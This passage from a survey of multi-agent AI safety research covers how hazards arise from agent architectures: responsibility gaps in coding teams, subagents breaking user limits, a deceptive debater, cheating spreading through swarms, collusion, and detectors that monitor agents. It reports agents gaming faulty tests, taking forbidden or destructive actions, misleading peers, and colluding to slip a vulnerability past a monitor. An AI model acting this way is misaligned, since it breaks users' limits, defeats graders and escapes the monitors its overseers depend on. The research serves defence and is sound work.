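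The researchers ran each model about 30 times in each set-up. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news job and the largest on the sepsis job, so an operator who had tested it only on the news job would have had no warning of the other gap. This is strong evidence against relying on a better model, although it covers only one developer's models and a different kind of harm from the one Hagag and colleagues studied.

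Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. A coder responsible for one module may never run the finished program, or may see that it misses patients and leave the problem to another agent. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Among runs that were alike on these three points, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news job, it shrank only from 12 to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. The sepsis result is only a correlation, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

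The effects of the remedies are better evidence for the explanation, because the researchers assigned the remedies at random. In one, the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, enough to close the gap, but raised the news score by only 1.5. In another, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing the work, which added 15 points on sepsis and 5 on news. Combining the two added 32 points on sepsis and 8.5 on news, and was the most reliable remedy.

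More obvious remedies were unreliable. Reviewers did not consistently help, even when told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job but not others. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

### Strong coordinators with cheap workers

When agents delegate work, they can also lose the limits that an honest user sets. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, where a limit still appears in the original request but no longer governs the action that matters. In July 2026, for example, a user asked OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

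*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of this case, measured this kind of failure on 600 office tasks. A typical task is to prepare a batch of payments but issue none until the user approves. The agents have the tools to do both, and nobody attacks them. Averaged over five models, single agents took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of peers in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one layer of supervision to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed more tasks than peers, 97% compared with 86%.

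Eight peers took forbidden actions in about 0.6% of tasks, while three layers of supervisors with eight workers did so in 19.8%, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. But deeper hierarchies also involve more handoffs and tool calls, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the rise to depth alone.

Model quality affects how safe a hierarchy is, but upgrading only the coordinator can make it more dangerous. In hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, agents took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 9.4% with only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, and 24.9% with Sol as coordinator and Nano as workers. Sol lost or weakened the user's limits in nearly half of its hierarchical runs, usually when it first restated the task. Sol workers mostly avoided forbidden actions anyway, but Nano workers didn't. Developers have a reason to upgrade only the coordinator,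 because upgrading the workers too would cost more.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that unmodified versions of Claude Code and Codex are similarly vulnerable to false claims. When a forged record supported a wrong answer, agents abandoned a correct answer in at most 2% of cases if the subagents were in the same tier as the lead agent, but in 11% to 61% of cases if the subagents were weaker.

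### What separate tests can reveal

By the test for Premise 1, a hazard is structure-specific if removing one feature of the architecture removes the harm. The sepsis failure largely fits this definition. Naming a safety lead closed the average gap without changing the graph, so the feature responsible was the division of responsibility. The *MasDrift* results are the best evidence that a hierarchy itself can cause a hazard, since the same number of workers with the same tools rarely overstepped when organized as peers. In the browser star, the hazard depended on how the coordinator divided the work.

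The consulting failures fit the definition less well. Across 90 randomly chosen organisations, Shen and colleagues found that the ethics gap depended little on how they connected the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical consulting teams. Under prompts that put business first, Opus 4.7 did worse in the hierarchy across all the scored proposals, but worse in the flat team across only the four scenarios with complete data. This hazard may occur in groups of agents in general.

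Testing the model alone would miss most of these failures. On the *MasDrift* tasks, Sol took forbidden actions in 1.0% of cases when working alone and Nano in 0.3%, but together they did so in 24.9%. Testing each agent in its role would reveal more. A tester who sent whole harmful requests to the browser coordinator, using its real prompt, would find that it refused far fewer than the single agent did. But testing agents one at a time would still not expose the worker that fills in a subject line, because complying with that instruction is normally right.

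A general tool can still catch many of these failures if it examines more than one agent at a time. It can run the finished sepsis program on real patient records, however many agents wrote it. It can also compare each action with the user's original request. Xu and colleagues built a guard that does this without using the graph. It reduced forbidden actions with every combination of models they tested, while the share of tasks completed fell by 1.6 points. The user's request is available in every architecture, although a guard that scores each message by itself doesn't use it. The hazards of delegation therefore support Premise 1 (some hazards depend on the architecture) much better than Premise 3 (the information common to all architectures can't reveal the danger).

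## Hazards of debates, swarms and markets

Debates and swarms can fail because agents read and copy one another's work. In a market, agents can harm each other or the public even when each does exactly what its owner wants.

### A dishonest debater

A debater that argues confidently for a wrong answer can persuade the others. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, where three agents debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. When one agent had to defend a wrong answer throughout, the vote's accuracy usually fell by 10% to almost 40%.

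Part of that loss came from the dishonest agent's own vote, one of the three, rather than from persuasion. The change in accuracy from the first round to the last measures persuasion better, because that vote was the same in both. Groups running GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 points, while groups running GPT-4o lost at most 6 and became more accurate on two of the four sets of questions.

Attackers have improved along with models, so GPT-4o's resistance does not show that newer models remove the hazard. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to mislead its own group. Against three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, it cut accuracy on hard exam questions from 69% to 25%. Only the honest agents voted, so the whole drop came from persuasion. A language model monitoring the debates flagged the dishonest agent in only 13% of them.

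The same researchers largely removed the effect by training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attacker. Because this training changes only the agents and not the network, a developer could use it in any architecture where agents read their peers. However, an agent trained this way may also ignore a peer that is right.

### Agreement that is not evidence

A debate can also mislead its users even when every debater is honest, because people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong in about 1.5% of cases. If they always err together, a unanimous answer is wrong in 20% of cases, even though each agent is just as accurate and the user sees the same vote.

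Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how far debate moves a group from the first case towards the second. They calculated the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer a question correctly. Three agents count as three voters when ρ is 0 and as only one when it is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, so ρ was between 0.90 and 0.97. Agents that reconsidered their answers just as often, but without seeing anyone else's, counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

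Debate improved accuracy only slightly. After three rounds, accuracy was 1.2 points higher than in the agents' first vote for two of the three models, and a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points higher for the third. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, debate raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. All three models were small (8 to 10 billion parameters), so these figures may not hold for larger ones.

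Agents often switch answers as soon as they read their peers' responses. Batra and colleagues made agents answer before writing any reasoning of their own. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this early answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The reasoning that follows may therefore only justify a choice the agent has already made. The switches tend to enlarge the existing majority. Groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

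This loss of disagreement can also weaken other safety tools. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. On 291 pieces, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous.

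Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. One vote can change a seven-vote majority only if the split is 4–3. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases (each piece of code paired with each judge). After one round of debate, it changed none. The loss was small, but the same problem applies to any tool that uses disagreement to decide which verdicts need a closer look.

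The rise in unanimity is a borderline case of a structure-specific hazard. In Shu's control, judges looked at the code again without seeing any other verdict, and 79.6% of the rise still occurred. Most of the effect therefore comes from taking a second look, and debate only enlarges it.

Batra and colleagues' control suggests the opposite. After twelve rounds, about 36% of their initially divided groups were unanimous when agents reconsidered alone, compared with 94% to 99% when they debated. The choice of cases may explain the difference. Shu had to drop every piece of code for which any judge gave an unreadable reply, which removed more than half of the 600 pieces and most of the close votes. Batra and colleagues looked only at questions on which the agents had disagreed. Debate itself probably matters more on those harder cases.

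### When debate corrects errors

Honest debaters also correct one another. An experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In ordinary debates, agents adopted right answers from their peers more readily than wrong ones, by about 8 percentage points after adjustment.

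How much debate helps depends on what the agents believe at the start. Of 1,811 agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reflected alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a correct majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in logic puzzles. Agents that began in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran, but models differed clearly in how well they handled a wrong majority.

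A good starting majority doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Debate can also produce less agreement than self-correction. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running the small model Ministral-3-8B agreed on 55% of hard mathematics problems after correcting their own work but on only 42% after debating, because agents that held the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time.

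To detect false agreement, a tool would need the answer each agent gave before reading any others, and a log of what the agent read afterwards. It could then compare the first answers with the final ones and give little weight to agreement that appeared in between. Shu recommends checking the work before any second look. A general tool could store first answers for any architecture, but a tool that scores only the final answer can't tell whether the agents reached it independently or copied it from one another.

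### How cheating spreads in a swarm

Peers in a swarm copy methods as well as answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected, which its instructions expressly forbade.

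The cheating spreads through a shared record of teammates' submissions. When one agent cheats, the automatic check marks its code as accepted. Other agents open the record and find a method that works and a sign that the system allows it. They write their own versions, which also enter the record. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

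| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

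One accepted cheat was usually enough to lead to more cheating. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. An honest teammate's warning helped far more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

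The evidence that cheating spreads through a network comes from a single programming problem. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether the pattern of connections mattered. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about 80% of them ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

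The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other models in its family may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What a check on each agent would miss

About 93% of the agents would have passed a test in which each solved a problem alone. Even in teams of 7 or 256, only 2 of 314 agents cheated when the shared record was empty. But the same model cheated 94% of the time once the record held an accepted cheat, so a certificate based on solo tests would have been badly wrong about the agents' behavior in a team.

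Checking each submission worked much better. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it read, and such a reviewer would work in any architecture. But a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, so the reviewer didn't stop the copying. If it also caught those copies, the harm would mostly be wasted work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers study whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

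Agents also cheated without a swarm. Vaid told some single agents only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when the record listed it as their own earlier attempt. An agent working alone with a memory file could therefore start copying its own earlier cheats.

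The hazard passes the test for Premise 1, since emptying the record removes most of the harm. But in Yang and colleagues' terms it is an amplified effect, because a swarm mainly makes an agent more likely to come across an accepted cheat. This helps general tools, because a tester can expose the weakness by planting such a cheat in one agent's files, without building a swarm. To track how cheats spread during real use, a tool would also have to record which earlier submissions each agent opened and how the system labelled them.

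### Collusion and other failures without a faulty agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures between agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In collusion, agents cooperate when they ought to compete. The paper excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, so its categories indicate where to look for structure-specific hazards.

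A driving experiment shows how two agents that are sound individually can be unsafe together. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without this training failed in 2. Each driver would pass a test in its own country, so a tool would have to compare the two agents' rules to find the problem.

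Collusion can be even harder to detect because it may need no messages. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Such a program can learn that a rival quickly matches any price cut, so neither seller gains by cutting. Prices can then stay high without any program breaking a rule.

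These programs were much simpler than language models, and higher margins could partly reflect better forecasts of demand. Still, collusion is a clear case of a structure-specific hazard, because it requires more than one seller. A guard that reads messages would have none to check. An investigator would need the prices and costs of all the competing sellers over time, which no single owner is likely to have.

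### The advantage of answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which language models act as agents for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

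Customers' agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business could therefore gain more from replying faster than from lowering its price. This is a prediction, because the simulated businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales.

Longer lists of search results also made customers worse off. When agents received 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. But when the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so a market with agents on both sides can produce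 a good outcome.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, false reports about their rivals or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them are more useful than the exact rates.

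The preference for first offers is a borderline case. A tester could find it without a market, by sending a single agent three offers in succession. But its consequence depends on a market, because businesses would have no reason to race unless many customers' agents shared the habit. Each payment would look like an ordinary purchase to a monitor that checked only payments. To detect the preference, the monitor would also need the arrival time of each offer and the terms of the offers that the agent didn't wait for or compare.

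### Separate agents for separate users

People who share a resource can now each send an agent to claim part of it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios across four settings. No agent was malicious, and the users' requests competed but left room for compromise.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to merge their changes into shared code before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. The table shows the results as percentages of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, success means booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the routine patient.

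| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents that could message each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared AI budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merging code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A monitor that measured only the group's total output would therefore have rated those runs better, although some users had lost their work.

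Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, this lead gave the team an agent responsible for the whole, which it had lacked. In a real market, however, competing owners may not accept a common lead.

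The clinic shows that separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators, although the coordinators might also have improved with those instructions. Since better instructions closed the gap without changing who owned the agents or who could message whom, much of the failure came from the agents' default behavior. A lack of communication doesn't explain the failure either. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them.

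In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but had it in context when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time, often because it paid before the message arrived.

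Someone reading a log of sent messages might wrongly conclude that this agent knew about the request and ignored it. The tool needs a record of what each agent had read when it acted. Paliskara and colleagues used such a record to block payment until the agent had read all its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed cases, 73% succeeded with the block and 46% without it. The same rule would suit any architecture in which agents receive messages while they work.

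### When every agent makes the same choice

Hammond and colleagues warn that many agents may fail together because they will run on a few similar models. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates this hazard almost completely from the behaviour of any single agent. Groups of nine agents read the same record and made requests that could complete up to eight jobs. When too many agents made the same choice, some jobs were left undone.

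The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt, using the same number for all nine agents in some groups and a different number for each agent in others. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the two sets of prompts were identical and only the grouping differed.

Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed an average of 5.1 jobs when the agents shared a number and 7.3 when their numbers differed. Gemini's average rose from 5.5 to 7.3. Yet overall, the agents chose each option about as often in both conditions. Sol's agents chose option A, the most popular, 160 times out of 216 in one condition and 158 in the other. The different numbers spread those choices more evenly across the groups. Different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku, because its agents always chose A.

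Testing these agents one at a time could not have distinguished the safe grouping from the wasteful one, because both contained the same prompts and nearly the same mix of answers. A tool would have to record which agents drew on the same resource and count the choices within each group. It would not need to know which agents send messages to each other.

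## Do defences carry over from one architecture to another?

Premise 4 holds only if topology-aware tools beat general ones and keep their advantage when the network changes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give better evidence on the second point than on the first. Researchers have trained detectors on some topologies and tested them on others. If the training covers varied topologies, a new topology hurts detection much less than a new kind of attack or a new source of data.

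### How a graph-based detector works

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that runs after each round of messages. Several later papers, including *SAIGuard* (2026), use it for comparison.

First, a small language model turns each agent's messages into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each channel also gets a vector that summarises the messages sent along it.

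A graph neural network then updates every agent's vector using the vectors of the agents it reads:

new *h*ᵢ = combine(*h*ᵢ, aggregate of ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ) over every agent *j* that *i* reads)

Here *h*ᵢ is agent *i*'s vector, *e*ᵢⱼ is the vector for the channel between *i* and *j*, and ψ is a learned function. Repeating the update brings in information from agents two or more steps away. A final function turns each agent's vector into the probability that the agent is an attacker or has been influenced by one. The network learns from runs in which the researchers know which agents are bad.

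Finally, the software cuts the outgoing channels of each suspected agent, so no other agent reads its messages in the next round. This limits the spread of an attack but can't prevent the first infection.

In the research team, the coder's score would depend partly on what the web reader had sent it. The same sentence from the coder could therefore get different scores in a chain and a star. But the update rule is the same however many agents the coder reads, so the detector runs unchanged on any graph. Because it is both general and topology-aware, it is a counterexample to Premise 2, that a general tool scores only what all architectures share.

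Labelled attacks are hard to collect, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on harmless runs alone. They describe each agent by its own message, the average message of its neighbours and the average message of the whole group. They make fake attackers by adding random noise to some agents' vectors, then train the detector to place normal agents close together and the fakes far away. In use, an agent's suspicion score is its average similarity to all the agents, with the sign reversed:

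score(*i*) = −(1/*N*) × the sum of similarity(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) over all *N* agents *j*

where *z*ᵢ is the detector's final vector for agent *i*. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also looks for anomalies in the graph, at two levels of detail. Both methods assume that a bad agent writes differently from the rest.

### One detector on four topologies

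Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on graphs in which GPT-4o-mini agents were connected by between a fifth and all of the possible channels. They then tested it on chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers to commonsense questions when some agents were attackers.

| Topology | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
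|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| Tree | 29% | 45% | 32% |
| Star | 29% | 49% | 29% |
| Random | 29% | 54% | 29% |

The share stayed close to its starting level in all four, so the detector stopped nearly all of the spread. After training on groups of eight agents, the detector also kept attack success between 0% and 12% in groups of 20 to 80, compared with 23% to 51% without a defence.

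Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a G-Safeguard detector trained on varied graphs works on a few regular ones. Their conclusion that it transfers easily to unseen topologies goes further than these results support, as does their suggestion that it would cope with constantly changing ones. They did not train a detector on one topology and test it on another.

Changing the model weakened G-Safeguard far more than changing the topology did. With GPT-4o-mini agents, the detector cut the success rate of attacks through tools from 26–48% to 3–4%, depending on the topology. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, it raised the success rate of the same attacks in all four topologies, from 17–26% to 24–29%. The detector may have cut off honest agents that would have corrected the others.

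G-Safeguard also did worse when it was tested on a different threat from the one it had trained on. Miao and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On attacks that plant false memories, G-Safeguard scored 0.94 to 0.96 after training on such attacks, but only 0.60 to 0.64 after training on prompt injection. When the threat stayed the same, its scores on the four topologies differed by at most 0.03.

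BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 on memory attacks after the same change, about as well as before, but its scores depended more on the topology. In one test with mathematics questions, it scored 0.60 on the tree and 0.76 on random graphs. The attack success rates in that paper also make every detector look better than it would in real use. Each run had exactly three attackers and the software always cut off the three most suspicious agents, whereas a real operator wouldn't know how many to remove.

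### Training on one shape and testing on another

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the test that the G-Safeguard paper lacks. Its tool, FGLGuard, lets several organisations train one detector by sharing model updates instead of their private logs. The detector closely resembles G-Safeguard's.

Four agents running GPT-5 Nano attempted 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by agents. A separate model judged whether each run was safe. The researchers repeated all the tasks on random graphs, chains, trees and stars, trained a detector for each topology, and tested every detector on 400 held-out tasks per topology. The table gives the AUROC.

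| Training topology | Tested on random | Tested on chain | Tested on tree | Tested on star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Ready-made G-Safeguard | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.557 |

Of the four architectures, random graphs give the broadest training. The detector trained on them scored 0.025 below the best score on the chain, 0.057 below on the tree and 0.040 below on the star. The gaps were much larger for the detectors trained on the chain, tree or star when they were tested on random graphs, where they scored 0.108 to 0.145 below the detector trained there.

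Only the larger losses are clearly more than noise, because each figure comes from a single training run. The 0.704 for random graphs was 0.726 when the researchers averaged five runs. With 400 test tasks, each score also has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, although testing all the detectors on the same tasks cancels some of that error when comparing them. The 0.025 loss on the chain could easily be due to chance.

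Detectors trained on one type of network were hardly specialised to it. The detector trained on stars matched the chain-trained detector on chains and did marginally better than the tree-trained detector on trees. An operator with a tree network would therefore gain almost nothing by training on trees rather than on another regular network.

Random graphs were probably harder because they had so few channels. Four agents have 12 possible one-way channels, and each random graph included about a fifth of them, or 2.4 on average. If each channel appears independently, the agent that gives the final answer reads no other agent in about half of the graphs (0.8³). The detector judges a run by its score for that agent, so in those cases it can use only the agent's own words. Yu, Jiang and colleagues found the weakest detection (0.550) with three agents, and they note that the final agent is often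 isolated in graphs of that size. A detector trained on chains or stars has presumably learned to rely on neighbours that are missing in many of the random graphs. The results may therefore not apply to graphs that are irregular but dense.

Compared with a broadly trained detector, a star detector gains 0.040 on stars and loses 0.135 on sparse random graphs. In a system that uses both, the specialist therefore has the higher average score only when random graphs make up less than roughly 23% of runs. The limit is roughly 15% for the chain detector and 34% for the tree detector. A system that redraws its own graph for each task could easily exceed these limits. Broad training also has a smaller worst-case loss, about 0.06 compared with at least 0.11 for each specialist.

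AUROC is only a proxy for harm, because it averages over all alarm thresholds and an operator uses one. A detector with an AUROC 0.04 lower than another's might miss many more attacks at that threshold, or no more than the other does.

### How much of the gap is a shift in the data

The large gap in the last row of the table seems to come mostly from the training task rather than the architecture, so it isn't good evidence of a large cost of generality (the extra harm a general tool lets through compared with the best tool for that architecture). On the star, the ready-made G-Safeguard scored 0.557 and a detector trained on stars scored 0.880. A detector trained on random graphs scored 0.840, though it had never encountered the star as a fixed design. Unlike the ready-made G-Safeguard, it had trained on the same kind of task.

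Using that detector as a halfway point splits the gap into two parts.

| Tested on | Ready-made detector | Same tasks, random graphs | Best detector | Share of the gap closed by training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.524 | 0.849 | 0.874 | 93% |
| Tree | 0.522 | 0.804 | 0.861 | 83% |
| Star | 0.557 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 88% |

On these figures, between 83% and 93% of the apparent performance loss from using a general detector is unrelated to the choice of topology. Yu, Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by retraining G-Safeguard without changing its design, which raised its score on the random graphs from 0.51 to 0.70.

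"Shift in the data" covers several changes, though. The ready-made detector was trained on synthetic attacks made through tools, in which particular agents were the attackers. The Agent-SafetyBench runs used different tasks and a different model for the agents, and their labels described the whole run instead of one agent. Some of the 83% to 93% therefore comes from a change in the threat. On data like its training data, the detector scored 0.999. On two other sets of attacks with planted attackers, it scored 0.33 and 0.29, so it usually rated honest agents as more suspicious than the attackers.

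Detectors trained on just one of four data sources also did poorly on the others, averaging only 0.54 to 0.57. A single detector trained on all four did better, scoring 0.67 on Agent-SafetyBench and 0.80 and 0.59 on two other safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentDojo. Detectors devoted to one source scored 0.73, 0.90 and 0.68 on the same benchmarks. Covering several sources therefore lowered scores by 0.05 to 0.10, somewhat more than covering several topologies did, but the shared detector also had less than half as many training examples from each source.

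The detectors that need no labelled attacks did worst. BlindGuard scored 0.47 to 0.52 on the chain, tree and star, and XG-Guard scored 0.44 to 0.52. On one set of runs with planted attackers, BlindGuard had scored 0.79 and XG-Guard 0.88. Yu, Jiang and colleagues explain that agents in an unsafe run tend to drift together, so no agent stands out. Such a detector would presumably also miss the coders who each left the sepsis program's failures to someone else. The method doesn't suit this kind of threat, so a version of BlindGuard built for stars would have the same problem.

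The transfer table can't settle Premise 4, because it compares broad training with narrow training and every detector in it uses the graph. The paper also tests three guards that use only the text, and they scored only 0.53 to 0.57 on random graphs. But none of them had been trained on these tasks, so they may be affected by the same shift as the ready-made G-Safeguard. A fair test would train a detector on the same runs with the channels deleted. Another would keep every message but shuffle the channels. If the scores barely changed, the detector would be learning from the text, and the graph would add little.

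### Collusion on an unchanged topology

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested whether defences carry over from one threat to another. The team, which overlaps with the one that compared thirteen architectures, built a framework for varying attacks, defences and topologies separately. They tried four defences:

- a safety prompt, which warns the agents about attacks;
- a monitor, a language model that scores each action by itself;
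- a guardian, which scores each action together with that agent's history;
- a dual-LLM design, in which a model without tools summarises untrusted material before the working agent reads it.

In one scenario, agents running GPT-5.4 fixed bugs in shared code while one compromised agent, or two agents working together, tried to insert a vulnerability. In the other, users asked agents running Qwen3-235B to do harmful things in a browser. In both scenarios, the agents were connected in a star network. The table shows attack success.

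| Defence | Code, one compromised agent | Code, two colluding agents | Browser, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 36% |
| Safety prompt | 64% | 40% | 7% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 10% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 9% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 9% |

The monitor's protection disappeared when two agents split an attack. One might add a harmless-looking function and the other a harmless-looking call to it, which create a flaw only in combination. The guardian's longer memory didn't help, because it covered one agent at a time. With 50 runs per figure, the monitor's true effect on collusion could be anything from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase, but even a 14-point reduction is far smaller than the 60-point reduction it achieved for attacks by a single agent.

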